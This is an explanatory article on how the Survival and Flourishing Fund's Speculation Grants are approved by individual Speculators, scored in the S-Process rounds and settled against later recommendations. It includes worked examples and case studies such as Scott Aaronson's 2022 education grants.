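# Speculation Grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund: how fast grants are made, scored and settled

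## What the fund does and why it added a faster kind of grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises donors on grants to organisations that work on the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. In practice, this is mostly work on the risks of advanced AI, with some on biosecurity, forecasting and other causes. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications and organises their evaluation, and the donors then decide what to give. Most of the money has come from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype.

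SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which passed the money on. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded the charity, established SFF with Tallinn's support. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund's year-by-year list, records $2.01 million for the first set of grants and $19.86 million for the main set for 2024. SFF expects its main set for 2026 to total $63.64 million.

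SFF makes most of its recommendations in rounds. A round is one long group evaluation that starts with an application deadline and ends with a published list of recommended grants. Since 2022, SFF has also offered Speculation Grants, which are faster. It gives certain individuals, called Speculators, a budget each, and a Speculator can approve a grant at any time of year without waiting for a round or for anyone else's agreement. The grant is then evaluated in the next round, and the result raises or lowers the Speculator's future budget.

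### Who does what

Applicants are usually charities or projects that charities host, though companies can apply too. A single form counts as both a request for a Speculation Grant and an application to the next round.

Recommenders read the applications in a round and rate them numerically. SFF and the donor draw up a list of candidate Recommenders, and SFF invites a group that changes from round to round, so an organisation turned down by one group may be assessed by quite different people a year later. Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the nine who agreed to be public.

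A Funder is a donor whose money a round allocates. Tallinn is the regular Funder. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, joined him in the second half of 2023, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is listed with him as a source of grants in 2026. A Funder decides how much to rely on each Recommender and can change the amounts at the end. Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities, which guide the Recommenders but don't bind them.

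Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the Speculators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, there are about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, all from Tallinn, and a typical individual budget of $400,000. SFF expects Speculators to tell each other what they have approved, but they don't need each other's consent.

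Some of the Speculators who approve early grants also sit on the panel of Recommenders that later scores such grants. Five of the nine publicly named Recommenders of 2025 (Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár) were also on the public list of Speculators that February. To address this, SFF excludes a Recommender's own numbers when it scores that person's picks.

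### How a round divides the money

SFF calls its evaluation the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". For each applicant, each Recommender states how much a further dollar would be worth at every level of funding, which produces a curve called a marginal value function. The value normally falls as funding rises, since the first $50,000 might pay for a group's only researcher and the tenth $50,000 for a nicer office. An algorithm then has the Recommenders take turns, and on each turn some money goes where it has the highest value on that Recommender's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

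Suppose, for example, that a Recommender values the first dollar to one applicant at 1 and the first dollar to a second applicant at 0.6. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for the first applicant and $300,000 for the second. If the Recommender has $150,000 to direct, the first $80,000 goes to the first applicant, because until then every dollar there is worth more than 0.6. The two applicants then share the remaining $70,000 so that the next dollar to each is always worth the same. The first ends with $100,000 and the second with $50,000, and a further dollar to either would be worth 0.5.

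The Recommenders look at the simulated grants, vote on which applications to discuss, debate them, revise their curves and run the simulation again. They repeat this process until their inputs become final at the last meeting. The Funder also has curves, which represent the value of deferring to each Recommender.

SFF designed the S-Process to favour grants that at least one Recommender is excited about over grants that everybody finds acceptable. In 2025, when SFF split its Recommenders into three tracks, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received a recommendation of $754,000, all of it from the six people in the Main Track and none from the six in the other two. SFF also added a simulated "mean" Recommender that year, which averaged everyone's curves, but it accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

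### The trouble with waiting for a round

In its guidance for 2026 applicants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says a round takes six to eight months. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay before the end of the year. An organisation that applied on the last day could expect an answer after about five months and money after perhaps eight.

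An organisation whose trouble starts in May faces a longer wait. SFF takes applications all year, but late ones roll over to the next round, and since 2024 it has held one main round a year instead of two. If the 2027 round keeps to the 2026 calendar, an organisation that applies in May 2026 would get the group's verdict about sixteen months later.

A large charity can live on its reserves while it waits for a grant, but a three-person research group whose other grant has just fallen through usually can't. Such a group might close in July, before a favorable evaluation arrives in September. Even if the Recommenders ranked every application perfectly, the money would still come too late for some of the best applicants.

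SFF could make decisions faster by running shorter rounds or by letting one person decide. Much of a round's length presumably comes from the part SFF values, in which a dozen people work through the same applications and change each other's minds, so shorter rounds would probably leave less time for that.

### The program of 2022

In 2022, SFF and Tallinn chose about 20 volunteers, then called Speculation Grantors, and gave them individual budgets totalling about $4 million, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Critch designed the speculation grant process and its software with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka had already helped SFF build the S-Process.

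The stated purpose was speed. SFF's account of the program describes grants that are "somewhat time sensitive" and cannot wait a few months for the next round to pay out. The original announcement comes with a caution as well: individuals chose these grants, not a committee that reflects the values of the whole fund, and the grants may or may not fit SFF's long-term vision. This reads like a disclaimer, and probably it was one, but it is also a fair description of the bargain. SFF got fast decisions by giving up the group's agreement in advance. (The early grants were certainly varied, running from a language model safety fund to a mathematics circle in Oregon.)

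SFF tells applicants that "to get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." The full application still goes to the Recommenders in the next round, and SFF counts the early money against whatever they recommend. SFF says most organisations now receive a Speculation Grant within a month of its approval. Approval can come as soon as a week after the request, though SFF sets no deadline for it.

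By early 2025, a Speculation Grant had also become the only guaranteed way into a round. A Speculator may therefore approve one to meet an emergency or simply to get a promising applicant into the round. Anyone judging the program by its original purpose has to distinguish these two uses.

Habryka has since become more critical of SFF. In a conversation with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, published as *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said he was proud of the work on the S-Process but that SFF had been "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allows. He was criticizing SFF more as a channel through which other people might distribute money than for Speculation Grants in particular. But Speculators also depend on SFF's approval, since formally they only recommend grants and SFF makes them.

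### Certificates of impact

SFF gives twenty people money to hand out on their own judgement, so it has to find out which of them are good at it. Using an idea older than the fund, it scores each grant later and adjusts their budgets accordingly.

In *Certificates of impact*, a post on the blog Rational Altruist, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) proposed that anyone who does something good could issue and sell a certificate for it. Buyers would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed themselves, so they should be willing to pay as much as they would, in hindsight, have paid to make the deed happen. Christiano gave the example of a malaria vaccine. Investors finance the project, and if it succeeds the developers share the certificates among them. A philanthropist who cares about malaria later buys the certificates. The investors guess which laboratory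 will succeed and bear the loss when they are wrong, so the philanthropist doesn't have to. Christiano also listed "speculation" among the uses of the scheme, meaning that someone buys a certificate early in the hope that others will come to see the work as valuable and pay more for the certificate.

A year later, *Certificates of impact* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) set out terms for such purchases. Sellers were to work out a price by asking how much money they would accept to do something else equally good. This general approach is called retroactive funding. According to *Certificate of impact* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the work receives some or all of its funding after completion, and the buyer of the certificate can claim credit for the impact.

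People have since built markets on this model. In the 2024 edition of ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander, some applicants received ordinary grants and the rest could offer their projects to investors, as *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* describes. The investors hope a retroactive funder will later buy them out.

SFF records each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", by analogy with a stock future. Its description of the later scoring calls these records certificates and says that Tallinn is, in effect, "buying back" the certificates. When an impact future settles, SFF adds an amount to the Speculator's budget that depends on the score and on a total that Tallinn chooses. The budget is an entry in a spreadsheet and does not belong to the Speculator. The better a Speculator's picks, the more grants they can recommend. Speculators don't make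 or lose any money, though SFF points out that their reputations may suffer or benefit.

Impact futures also cannot be traded. An undated sketch called *Speculation grants x hypercerts* gives an idea of what trading would involve, using hypercerts, a digital form of impact certificate. It first recasts SFF's existing process as one in which SFF issues the Speculator a certificate for the decision to make a grant, then offers to buy it back after the round. In later variants, the organisation that receives the grant issues certificates for its own work, passes a share to SFF or the Speculator, and might sell the rest to other funders. In the most general variant, the Speculator supplies the initial money and the fund commits beforehand to a settlement process, so that Speculators know what to expect. SFF makes no such commitment, and says explicitly that its description of settlement is not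 binding and may change.

Dropping personal profit removes one reason to make a bad grant. It also makes the scheme less attractive to outsiders with money and good judgement, who under the original plan would have looked for neglected projects because they could profit from funding them. SFF instead has to find its Speculators itself, and it relies on their wanting a larger say in where Tallinn's money goes.

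SFF also evaluates grants earlier than Christiano's scheme does. In his example, a philanthropist buys the certificate for a vaccine that already exists. SFF's Recommenders score a Speculation Grant in the next round, perhaps only weeks or months after a Speculator approved it, when the organisation may have barely started to spend the money. By then they can mostly judge whether the organisation still looks like a good use of funds, so a Speculator is betting on the next Recommenders' opinion much more than on how the work turns out. Waiting for real results would have been closer to the original idea, but it could have left the Speculators' budgets empty for years.

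## Requesting a Speculation Grant and entering the main round

Organisations apply through the same form, the SFF Funding Rolling Application, whether they need money next month or can wait for a round. In 2024, applicants had to write a long document about the organisation, link to it from a rolling application, and then use that application's ID number to file a separate request for a Speculation Grant. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, someone who had served as a Recommender called the application "exceptionally long and annoying" and objected that applicants had to explain why they needed money quickly even if they didn't. By February 2025 SFF had merged the forms, so applicants no longer had to file a separate request.

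### From the form to the first payment

SFF recommends grants only to organisations. A non-profit must already have charity status or a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives and administers money for a project without charity status. Independent researchers also need a sponsor, and must have the agreement in place before they apply. Many small projects do find sponsors. In the 2025 results, the researcher John Wentworth has his own entry for $258,000, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. Another charity, Ashgro, is the recipient for eight entries, one of them shared.

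Companies must be incorporated and have a company bank account. SFF can recommend money to charities in any country that the US doesn't consider an adversary, but companies usually need to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. A company elsewhere may have to accept stricter terms, such as firmer commitments to open-source development. By default, all grantees must release their intellectual property openly, with exceptions for things that openness might weaken, such as components designed to reveal tampering.

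The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since replaced, shows how much an applicant had to prepare. SFF asked for an organisation chart, an anonymised list of salaries, a one-page budget and a rough figure for the funds already available. It also asked which other funders had said no, the applicant's guess at the reason, and which past supporters were "conspicuously absent" this time. Applicants named a base amount, a minimum and, optionally, a maximum, and described what they would do with about half the base amount. A Recommender judging the value of each further dollar would want roughly this information.

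An applicant that sets a high minimum risks getting nothing. If its minimum were $10,000 and the round arrived at $5,000, SFF would pass the $5,000 on to other applicants.

After an applicant submits the form, SFF sends a confirmation with an application ID and a link for making changes. Any Speculator may then contact the applicant with questions, but none has to. Six of the 18 Speculators publicly listed in February 2025 gave an email address, so an applicant could also write to one of them, but SFF won't review a proposal sent by email instead of through the form.

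If a Speculator approves a grant, SFF's staff contact the organisation about payment, but SFF doesn't pay the grant itself. Most of the money for charities comes from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts. Companies get their grants from Survival and Flourishing Corp, a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn. In either case, checks on the recipient can add one to three months, according to SFF's general FAQ, updated in March 2026.

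The Recommenders then evaluate the same application in the round. SFF requires them to at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, and the applicant learns the result when SFF announces its recommendations. Only organisations recommended in the round can get feedback, so an organisation may receive early money from an enthusiastic Speculator and then nothing from the round, without learning why.

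### How the early money counts against the later money

Let Y be the Speculation Grant and Z the total that the round recommends for the same organisation. After the round, the organisation is due a further

max(0, Z − Y),

which is the difference between the two if Z is larger, and zero otherwise. Over both payments the organisation therefore gets whichever of Y and Z is larger.

Suppose a Speculator approves $50,000 and the Recommenders later recommend $200,000 in the main round. The organisation then receives another $150,000. It gets the first $50,000 months sooner, but its total is still $200,000.

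Now suppose the round recommends only $20,000. Z − Y is −$30,000, so the later payment is zero and the organisation keeps the full $50,000. SFF doesn't ask for the $30,000 excess back or deduct it from grants in later rounds, because it treats the deduction as settled once the round is over.

In the 2025 round, the AI & Democracy Foundation was due another $85,000 on top of its Speculation Grant. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on food supply after global catastrophes, had already received more than the round recommended.

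| Case | Speculation Grant (Y) | Round's recommendation (Z) | Later payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a high recommendation | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Example with a low recommendation | $50,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation, 2025 | $110,000 | $195,000 | $85,000 | $195,000 |
| ALLFED, 2025 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

So an applicant can't lose money by accepting a Speculation Grant, but SFF warns that a poor evaluation may hurt the reputation of both the organisation and the Speculator who backed it. SFF says a good evaluation can help, because people see the Speculator's budget grow as a result. In the $200,000 example, the organisation can point to one person's early confidence and a group's later agreement. In the $20,000 example, it has an extra $30,000, but the public can see that the group was less impressed.

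The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results list each organisation's Speculation Grant beside its recommendation, so anyone can work out ALLFED's excess of $10,000, but they don't name the Speculators who approved the grants. The list omits organisations for which the round recommends nothing.

The later payment may also come with a condition. In 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn matches outside donations up to a set amount. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience had a Speculation Grant of $60,000 and a recommendation of $82,000. The remaining $22,000 was a one-to-one matching pledge, so the association had to raise $22,000 from other donors by the end of March 2026 to collect all of it. Applicants opt into matching, and the S-Process algorithm gave a boost to those who did.

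Since 2024, the Recommenders have usually considered an application only if it had a Speculation Grant. If they would have considered it anyway, the grant works like an advance on money the organisation would have received without it, with a guaranteed minimum.

### How the grant became the way in

In 2023 a Speculation Grant was still optional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* set a deadline of 30 January for the round and invited organisations that applied by 23 January to request some of their money early, up to $200,000 from each Speculator who approved. The *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* set similar terms, with a deadline of 27 June and a cut-off of 20 June for early requests. Applications that missed the early cut-off, or didn't request early money, still went to the Recommenders. The Recommenders could also consider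 late applications, but didn't have to read them.

The rule changed with the next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* said that "for the first time" applicants had to submit a Speculation Grant request to be eligible. In the announcement's questions and answers, SFF explained that applicants also had to be awarded the grant, and that it would automatically discard applications without a request.

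SFF gave no direct reason for the change. It came closest when it told Recommenders that their time is "a finite resource", so they only had to skim the applications that had Speculation Grants and could ignore the rest. That would be a sensible reason, because SFF split its panel of twelve Recommenders into three tracks that year and opened every eligible application to all three. Each weak application would have taken a little of twelve people's time, whereas a Speculator could keep it out by doing nothing.

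Zvi Mowshowitz, who was both a Speculator and a Recommender, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that an application needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants unless someone actively asked for it to be considered. He calls the requirement "a strong quality filter" and says it greatly raised the average quality of the applications that reached the round. He still apologises to projects he might have supported with more time to investigate them.

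That is good evidence that the requirement saved Recommenders' time, but weaker evidence that the Speculators kept out the right applications, because Recommenders have little reason to study applications that never reach them. Some Speculators also sit on the panel, so the panel was likely to approve of the selection.

The 2025 results are consistent with a minimum of $10,000. Seven entries have a Speculation Grant of exactly that amount, and none has a smaller one. One of them is The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, for which the round then recommended $336,000. The $10,000 can't have done much for an organisation that could use $336,000, so the Speculator presumably made the grant to get it into the round.

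### Getting in without a Speculator

A Recommender can also admit an application directly, without a Speculation Grant, which SFF calls whitelisting. Recommenders can't whitelist applications that were late for the current round or eligible for an earlier one.

SFF says this is rare, and applicants can do little to bring it about. SFF keeps Recommenders' names private by default, so applicants may not know whom to persuade. However, Recommenders may invite organisations to apply, and one who did would presumably be willing to whitelist the application if no Speculator funded it.

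Six of the 88 entries in the 2025 results have no Speculation Grant beside them. Two of the six belong to organisations that had one for another project. The other four probably got in through a Recommender, although the results don't include the route each one took. About 40 Speculators had passed over or never read these four applications, but they did well in the main round. The largest recommendation among them was $600,000 for the Civic AI Security Program, with contributions from Recommenders in all three tracks. These cases show that Speculators sometimes miss good applications, but they can't establish how often, because there are only a few and Recommenders whitelist only what they already like.

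### What the 95% figure means

SFF's 2026 guidance says that over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, says in one listing that the grant is "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants" and in another that over 95% of applications receive one. Both listings are wrong because SFF's figure covers only applications that were evaluated, and either might mislead someone deciding whether to apply.

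SFF is counting the applications that Recommenders evaluated. An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to reach them, so nearly all of those applications have one. Suppose 500 organisations apply, Speculators approve grants for 100 of them, and Recommenders whitelist another four. Then 100 of the 104 evaluated applications, or 96%, have a Speculation Grant, although only 20% of the 500 applicants received one. If Speculators had approved 400 instead, the share of evaluated applications with a grant would rise only to 99%, while an applicant's chance of getting one would rise from 20% to 80%.

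An applicant's chances are unknown outside SFF. Neither its 2026 application announcement nor its 2025 results give the number of applications or unsuccessful requests, and SFF won't advise applicants on their odds. Mowshowitz's phrase "strong quality filter" suggests that Speculators turn down many requests, but it doesn't give a rejection rate. The size of the budgets probably doesn't keep most applicants out, because at $10,000 each, the Speculators' combined budget of roughly $20 million would pay for 2,000 applications to enter.

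### The 2026 calendar

In 2026 SFF ran a main round and three smaller theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. It planned to distribute $2 million to $4 million through each theme round and gave each its own Recommenders. In every round, Speculators had two weeks after the application deadline to approve grants that would count for entry.

| Round | Application deadline | Last approval for entry | Recommendations planned | Payment planned |
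|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 22 April | 6 May | September 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
| Climate change | 10 June | 24 June | By the end of November 2026 | By the end of March 2027 |
| Animal welfare | 24 June | 8 July | By the end of November 2026 | By the end of March 2027 |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | 8 July | 22 July | By the end of November 2026 | By the end of March 2027 |

If an organisation applied to the main round on 20 April and a Speculator approved a grant on 4 May, its application entered the round. If the approval came on 10 May, the organisation still got the money, but its application and the adjustment to the Speculator's budget had to wait for the next round. An organisation that applied on 25 April was too late for the main round, even if a Speculator approved a grant within days. SFF carried its application over to the next round, and a Speculator could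 still approve a grant in the meantime.

Applicants to theme rounds had to submit a supplementary form as well as the usual one. An organisation could enter more than one round only with separate projects, each with its own team, budget and plan for impact.

The Speculator who approved a grant also marked the application for the main round or a particular theme round, and could choose a different round from the applicant's if the chances there looked better. Recommenders in all three tracks of the main round could consider any application admitted to it, but only a theme round's own Recommenders considered the applications sent there.

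### When to apply

SFF advises applying early. A Speculator can only have a grant evaluated in the coming round if the application arrives by the deadline, and some Speculators wait until after the deadline to compare all the applicants. An organisation that applies on the last day can still persuade a Speculator who waits, but it has only two weeks to do so, while one that applies a month earlier has six weeks to answer questions and correct its application.

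On the older form, SFF warned that reviewers might disregard an application if its links weren't open to everyone. It also said that some reviewers look more favourably on applicants who allow wider sharing of their material, since outsiders can then check the facts. A rejected organisation can apply again the next year, and one with a past grant must reapply to get more money.

SFF says in its general FAQ that applicants generally have the best chance of approval while a round is open. After the last date for approvals, it notifies everyone who didn't get a grant. Their requests can still be approved later, but SFF calls the chance "small" and suggests applying again after the round ends, when Speculators are more likely to see the application.

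This is awkward for a program SFF created for organisations that can't wait. A research group that loses its main funder in August can request a grant the same day, and a Speculator could in principle approve it within a week. But in 2026 all four deadlines had passed by then, so by SFF's own account the group's chances would be below their best.

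## How a Speculator decides whom to fund and how much

To get a Speculation Grant, an applicant needs one of about 40 Speculators to open its application and decide, alone, that it deserves money. SFF publishes little about how Speculators choose. The best evidence comes from a few who have written about their own decisions, especially the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gave away $200,000 in early 2022 and explained his choices on his blog.

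### Who the Speculators are

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls Speculators "trusted individuals" and lets them stay anonymous. About 20 do, and the public list of February 2025 names 18 others. The list includes Critch and Habryka, who designed the program; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s; the philosopher Seth Lazar; and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Most of the 18 work on AI or write about its risks, but they may not be typical of the anonymous Speculators.

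The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes a Speculator's budget as a spreadsheet entry representing how much SFF plans to listen to that person's suggestions. The suggestions aren't binding, so SFF could refuse one.

Speculators had an average budget of about $200,000 when the program began. By December 2022, about 20 Speculators had roughly $10 million in total, or $500,000 each on average, according to *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, SFF's announcement on the EA Forum. The average was still $500,000 in February 2025, so the total budget grew between those dates because SFF added Speculators. The average is higher than the typical budget of $400,000, which suggests that a few Speculators have much more.

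### Approving a grant alone

A Speculator reads a request, asks the applicant questions if needed, picks an amount that fits within the remaining budget and, in 2026, marks the application for a round. Speculators tell each other about each grant, which helps them avoid funding the same need twice. SFF doesn't describe any way for one Speculator to veto another's choice.

SFF says approvals balance its mission, Tallinn's philanthropic priorities and the Speculator's personal reasoning about what makes a strong application, but it doesn't say how much weight each gets. When it added the theme rounds in 2026, it told Speculators to review applications as normal and fund organisations they considered valuable, but suggested they bear in mind that some proposals with little chance in earlier rounds might now have a better chance.

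SFF has no specialised Speculators. It chose each theme round's Recommenders for their expertise, but the same pool of Speculators decided which climate change or animal welfare applications would normally reach those experts. A Speculator who knows a great deal about AI alignment might therefore have to judge a carbon capture proposal, or leave it to a colleague who may know no more about it.

Letting people approve grants alone exposes SFF to the "unilateralist's curse". This is the problem that when any member of a group can act without the others, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. A commenter on SFF's forum announcement warned that the scoring could make it worse, because a Speculator might gamble on a risky project if a harmful grant can't score below zero. Even without that temptation, honest mistakes can be enough. Suppose a grant would do serious harm, and each of 40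 Speculators has a 2% chance of misjudging it badly enough to approve it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them approves it is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

If SFF required two approvals, the chance would fall to about 19%.

But the same arithmetic applies to a strange but excellent project. If each Speculator has a 2% chance of seeing its merit, it gets funded 55% of the time under the present rule and would be funded 19% of the time if two Speculators had to agree. The true figures would differ, because Speculators read some of the same blogs and don't all read every application. Whether the rule is good depends mostly on what share of the odd proposals are dangerous. The danger is small for a summer maths camp but could be much larger for research that might speed up dangerous technology.

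### When to approve and how much

A Speculator can approve a promising request immediately or wait until two weeks after the round's deadline, when all the competing applications are in. Waiting allows a better comparison and shortens the time before the round's result restores some of the budget. In 2026, a Speculator who approved a grant on the last day for the main round could expect that result about four months later. Speculators who want to reuse their budget soon therefore have a reason to wait until spring, even though the applicant may need the money in autumn.

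A Speculator who waits may find that the applicant has shut down or that another Speculator has already funded it. In the second case, the only loss is perhaps to the Speculator who waited, who doesn't get credit for the grant.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the 18 named Speculators, tells applicants that applying far from a deadline has some advantages because of how SFF handles these grants. In its general FAQ, SFF says that the chance of approval is generally best while a round is open. Both could be right, because Speculators have different habits. A Speculator who reads requests all year has more time for each one in the quiet months, but one who reads them only when a round opens may never notice a request submitted months earlier.

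A Speculator decides how much to give separately from whom to fund. With $400,000, they could make two grants of $200,000 or forty of $10,000, and a $10,000 grant has been enough to get an application into the round. If an organisation only needs to get in, a larger grant mostly gives it earlier access to money that the round would have recommended anyway.

An organisation that is running out of money needs a larger grant. Suppose it spends $20,000 a month, runs out at the start of April and can't expect payment from the round until the end of December. It needs $180,000 to cover those nine months, which is nearly half of a typical Speculator's budget. If the round later recommends $300,000, the Speculator's grant only made the first $180,000 arrive sooner. But if the round recommends $50,000, the organisation received the other $130,000 on one person's judgement.

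### The Recommenders' taste or one's own

SFF acknowledges that Speculators who want to keep making grants have a reason to guess what the Recommenders will like, because the Recommenders' scores determine the size of future budgets. It also says that Speculators may spend some or all of their budgets on things the S-Process is unlikely to value, and lets them decide what to prioritise.

Zvi Mowshowitz had been a Recommender in 2021 and received a $200,000 budget when the Speculation Grants program began. He could support an organisation nobody else liked when he was a Recommender, but as a Speculator he expected other people to score his choices, so he set a higher bar for grants he thought they would disagree with. For example, he was interested in helping people who work on long-term risks to live and work near each other, but he doubted that such projects would get funding in the round,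 so he found it hard to justify Speculation Grants for them.

He also considered what the other Speculators would do. He estimated that about half of them shared his strong interest in AI risks. He thought he could add more by backing people who were good at getting practical things done, whatever their field. He was also more open than most to AI safety research that doesn't rely on machine learning.

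Benson-Tilsen's interests are narrower. He wants to speed up research that could greatly increase human intelligence, particularly through reprogenetics, which would let parents make genetic choices for their future children. He publishes a list of projects he'd like to support and invites people to contact him. He also considers what the round is likely to fund. When someone pitched a project outside his field, he explained his lack of interest by saying that he focuses on technological interventions and that the plan seemed to need more money than SFF would probably give without very strong results.

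These are only two people, and both write in public much more than most grantmakers, but their accounts suggest that the prospect of being scored affects decisions. It probably discourages some careless grants. It may also discourage grants that only one well-informed person would make, which are arguably the ones for which SFF most needs individual Speculators.

### Scott Aaronson's $200,000

In January 2022 Tallinn invited Aaronson, who is best known for his work on quantum computing, to join the new program with a budget of $200,000. Aaronson announced this on his blog on 20 January in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) and gave readers a week to suggest charities.

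A pitch could be a single paragraph. If Aaronson liked it, he would commit a specific sum, provided the charity then applied to SFF, nothing disqualified it, and no other Speculator funded it first. He wanted small, little-known charities that would appeal to someone who thinks as he does. His list of interests included teaching advanced maths and science before college, endangered species, neglected approaches to climate change and pandemics, and (not entirely as a joke) anything good that would enrage his critics on Twitter.

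Aaronson ruled out quantum computing and AI risk because he expected to add little in either. Quantum computing already had plenty of money from governments and companies, and others at SFF already covered AI risk. His reasoning resembles Mowshowitz's, but Aaronson took it much further by excluding the fund's main cause.

Aaronson received more than 20 pitches from readers, including cash transfers to poor families, nature conservation and a food forest in Nebraska. On 4 February, fifteen days after the call, he announced nine grants in *Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!* (2022), all for maths, science or programming education before college.

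| Recipient | Amount | What it does or what the money was for | Name on SFF's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada/USA Mathcamp | $57,000 | COVID testing so that the camp could meet in person, and perhaps scholarships | Mathematics Foundation of America |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | Expanding an Ethiopian programming course to Jamaica | AddisCoder Inc. |
| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | A specialist school in rural Maine with a small budget | Same name |
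| Eugene Math Circle | $30,000 | Another year of classes in Oregon after a funding cut | Same name |
| Summer Science Program | $13,000 | Research experience for high-school students | Same name |
| MISE Foundation | $10,000 | Extra maths for top students in Ghana | Same name |
| Number Champions | $10,000 | Individual coaching for UK children who struggle with maths | Same name |
| Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics (BEAM) | $10,000 | Summer programs for underserved students | The Art of Problem Solving Initiative |
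| Powderhouse | $10,000 | A new experimental school in Massachusetts | Not listed |

SFF's list of 2022 grants includes the first eight, totaling $190,000, for exactly the amounts Aaronson announced. Mathcamp and BEAM appear under the names of the charities behind them. Powderhouse isn't listed. Aaronson had committed only to recommending the grant, so Powderhouse may never have completed an application, or it may have failed one of the checks.

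Aaronson hadn't planned to spend everything on education. He conceded that climate change, pandemics, poverty and the survival of democracy were higher global priorities, and that his friends who worried most about AI might be right. He said he chose education anyway because he trusted himself to tell good programs from bad ones, having attended Mathcamp at 15 and spent much of his career in maths and computer science education. He also wanted to make a public statement, because he thought advanced teaching was under attack in the United States.

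Aaronson argued that a program which helps the next great scientist at 15 could be worth far more than its cost, and that such programs have tiny budgets. An alumnus of the Maine school told him that it had about 130 students and had just celebrated raising more than its goal of $12,000. Aaronson gave the school two and a half times that goal, though he had never heard of it before the pitch. This grant is probably the best argument for his open call, which brought him a candidate that his own contacts hadn't.

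There was also a practical reason. Every recipient had to fill in SFF's application, which he described as somewhat time-consuming. A small maths program would do that for $20,000, but a large global health charity might not.

Some of the grants fit the program's original purpose better than others. The Eugene Math Circle had just lost its funding and Mathcamp had to prepare for that summer, so both needed money soon. The Summer Science Program asked for $13,000 to buy 13 chemostats, devices for growing microbes under steady conditions, and got the full amount in time to use them that summer. But BEAM's founder, Dan Zaharopol, told Aaronson that it wasn't immediately short of cash and that the publicity might be worth more to it than the money.

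Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future could reasonably ask whether these grants were a good use of SFF's budget. Tallinn's published priorities at the time listed education among the popular causes he was likely not to fund, because he wanted to concentrate on threats to human survival. Aaronson told a worried reader that neither Tallinn nor SFF had restricted him beyond the rules in his post, which required a charity registered in the US or the UK. The grants are therefore good evidence that Speculators really were free to choose. Whether the grants advanced the fund's mission depends on how likely a maths camp is to change the life of someone who later matters a great deal, and nobody has good estimates of that.

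That September, in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, Aaronson called the thank-you notes for the grants some of the most gratifying emails he'd ever received. The notes are better evidence of the need for the money than of what it achieved. A more substantial result was that a family foundation had read about the grants and asked him to help choose where to give another $250,000.

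One reader, Daniel Paleka, objected that opportunities of this kind were already well developed in the US and that the money would do more good almost anywhere else. Aaronson answered that the foundation could give only to US-registered charities, though these could work in any country. The objection is also relevant to his first set of grants, since only $50,000 of the $200,000 went to programs based outside the US, in Ethiopia, Ghana and the UK.

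The foundation was the Packard Foundation, whose chair was a longtime reader of the blog. Aaronson reported that November in *WINNERS of the Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that it gave $225,000 to PROMYS, a summer maths program for high-school students, and another $30,000 to AddisCoder. The total of $255,000 is more than his Speculation Grant budget. The money might have gone to similar programs without him, but the foundation approached him because of the first grants, so he deserves some of the credit. A score based on how much each dollar was worth to Mathcamp or AddisCoder would probably leave out his part in this later funding.

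Aaronson doesn't report in these posts how SFF's Recommenders scored his picks. He isn't among the 18 Speculators publicly named in February 2025, but he may have left the program, or the list may be incomplete.

### The other grants of 2022

SFF's list for 2022 has 24 grants worth $1,705,000, ranging from $10,000 to $250,000 with a median of $40,000. Aaronson's eight make up a third of the grants but only 11% of the money. The other sixteen average about $95,000, four times the average of his, so the other Speculators evidently preferred to make larger grants or backed organisations that needed more money.

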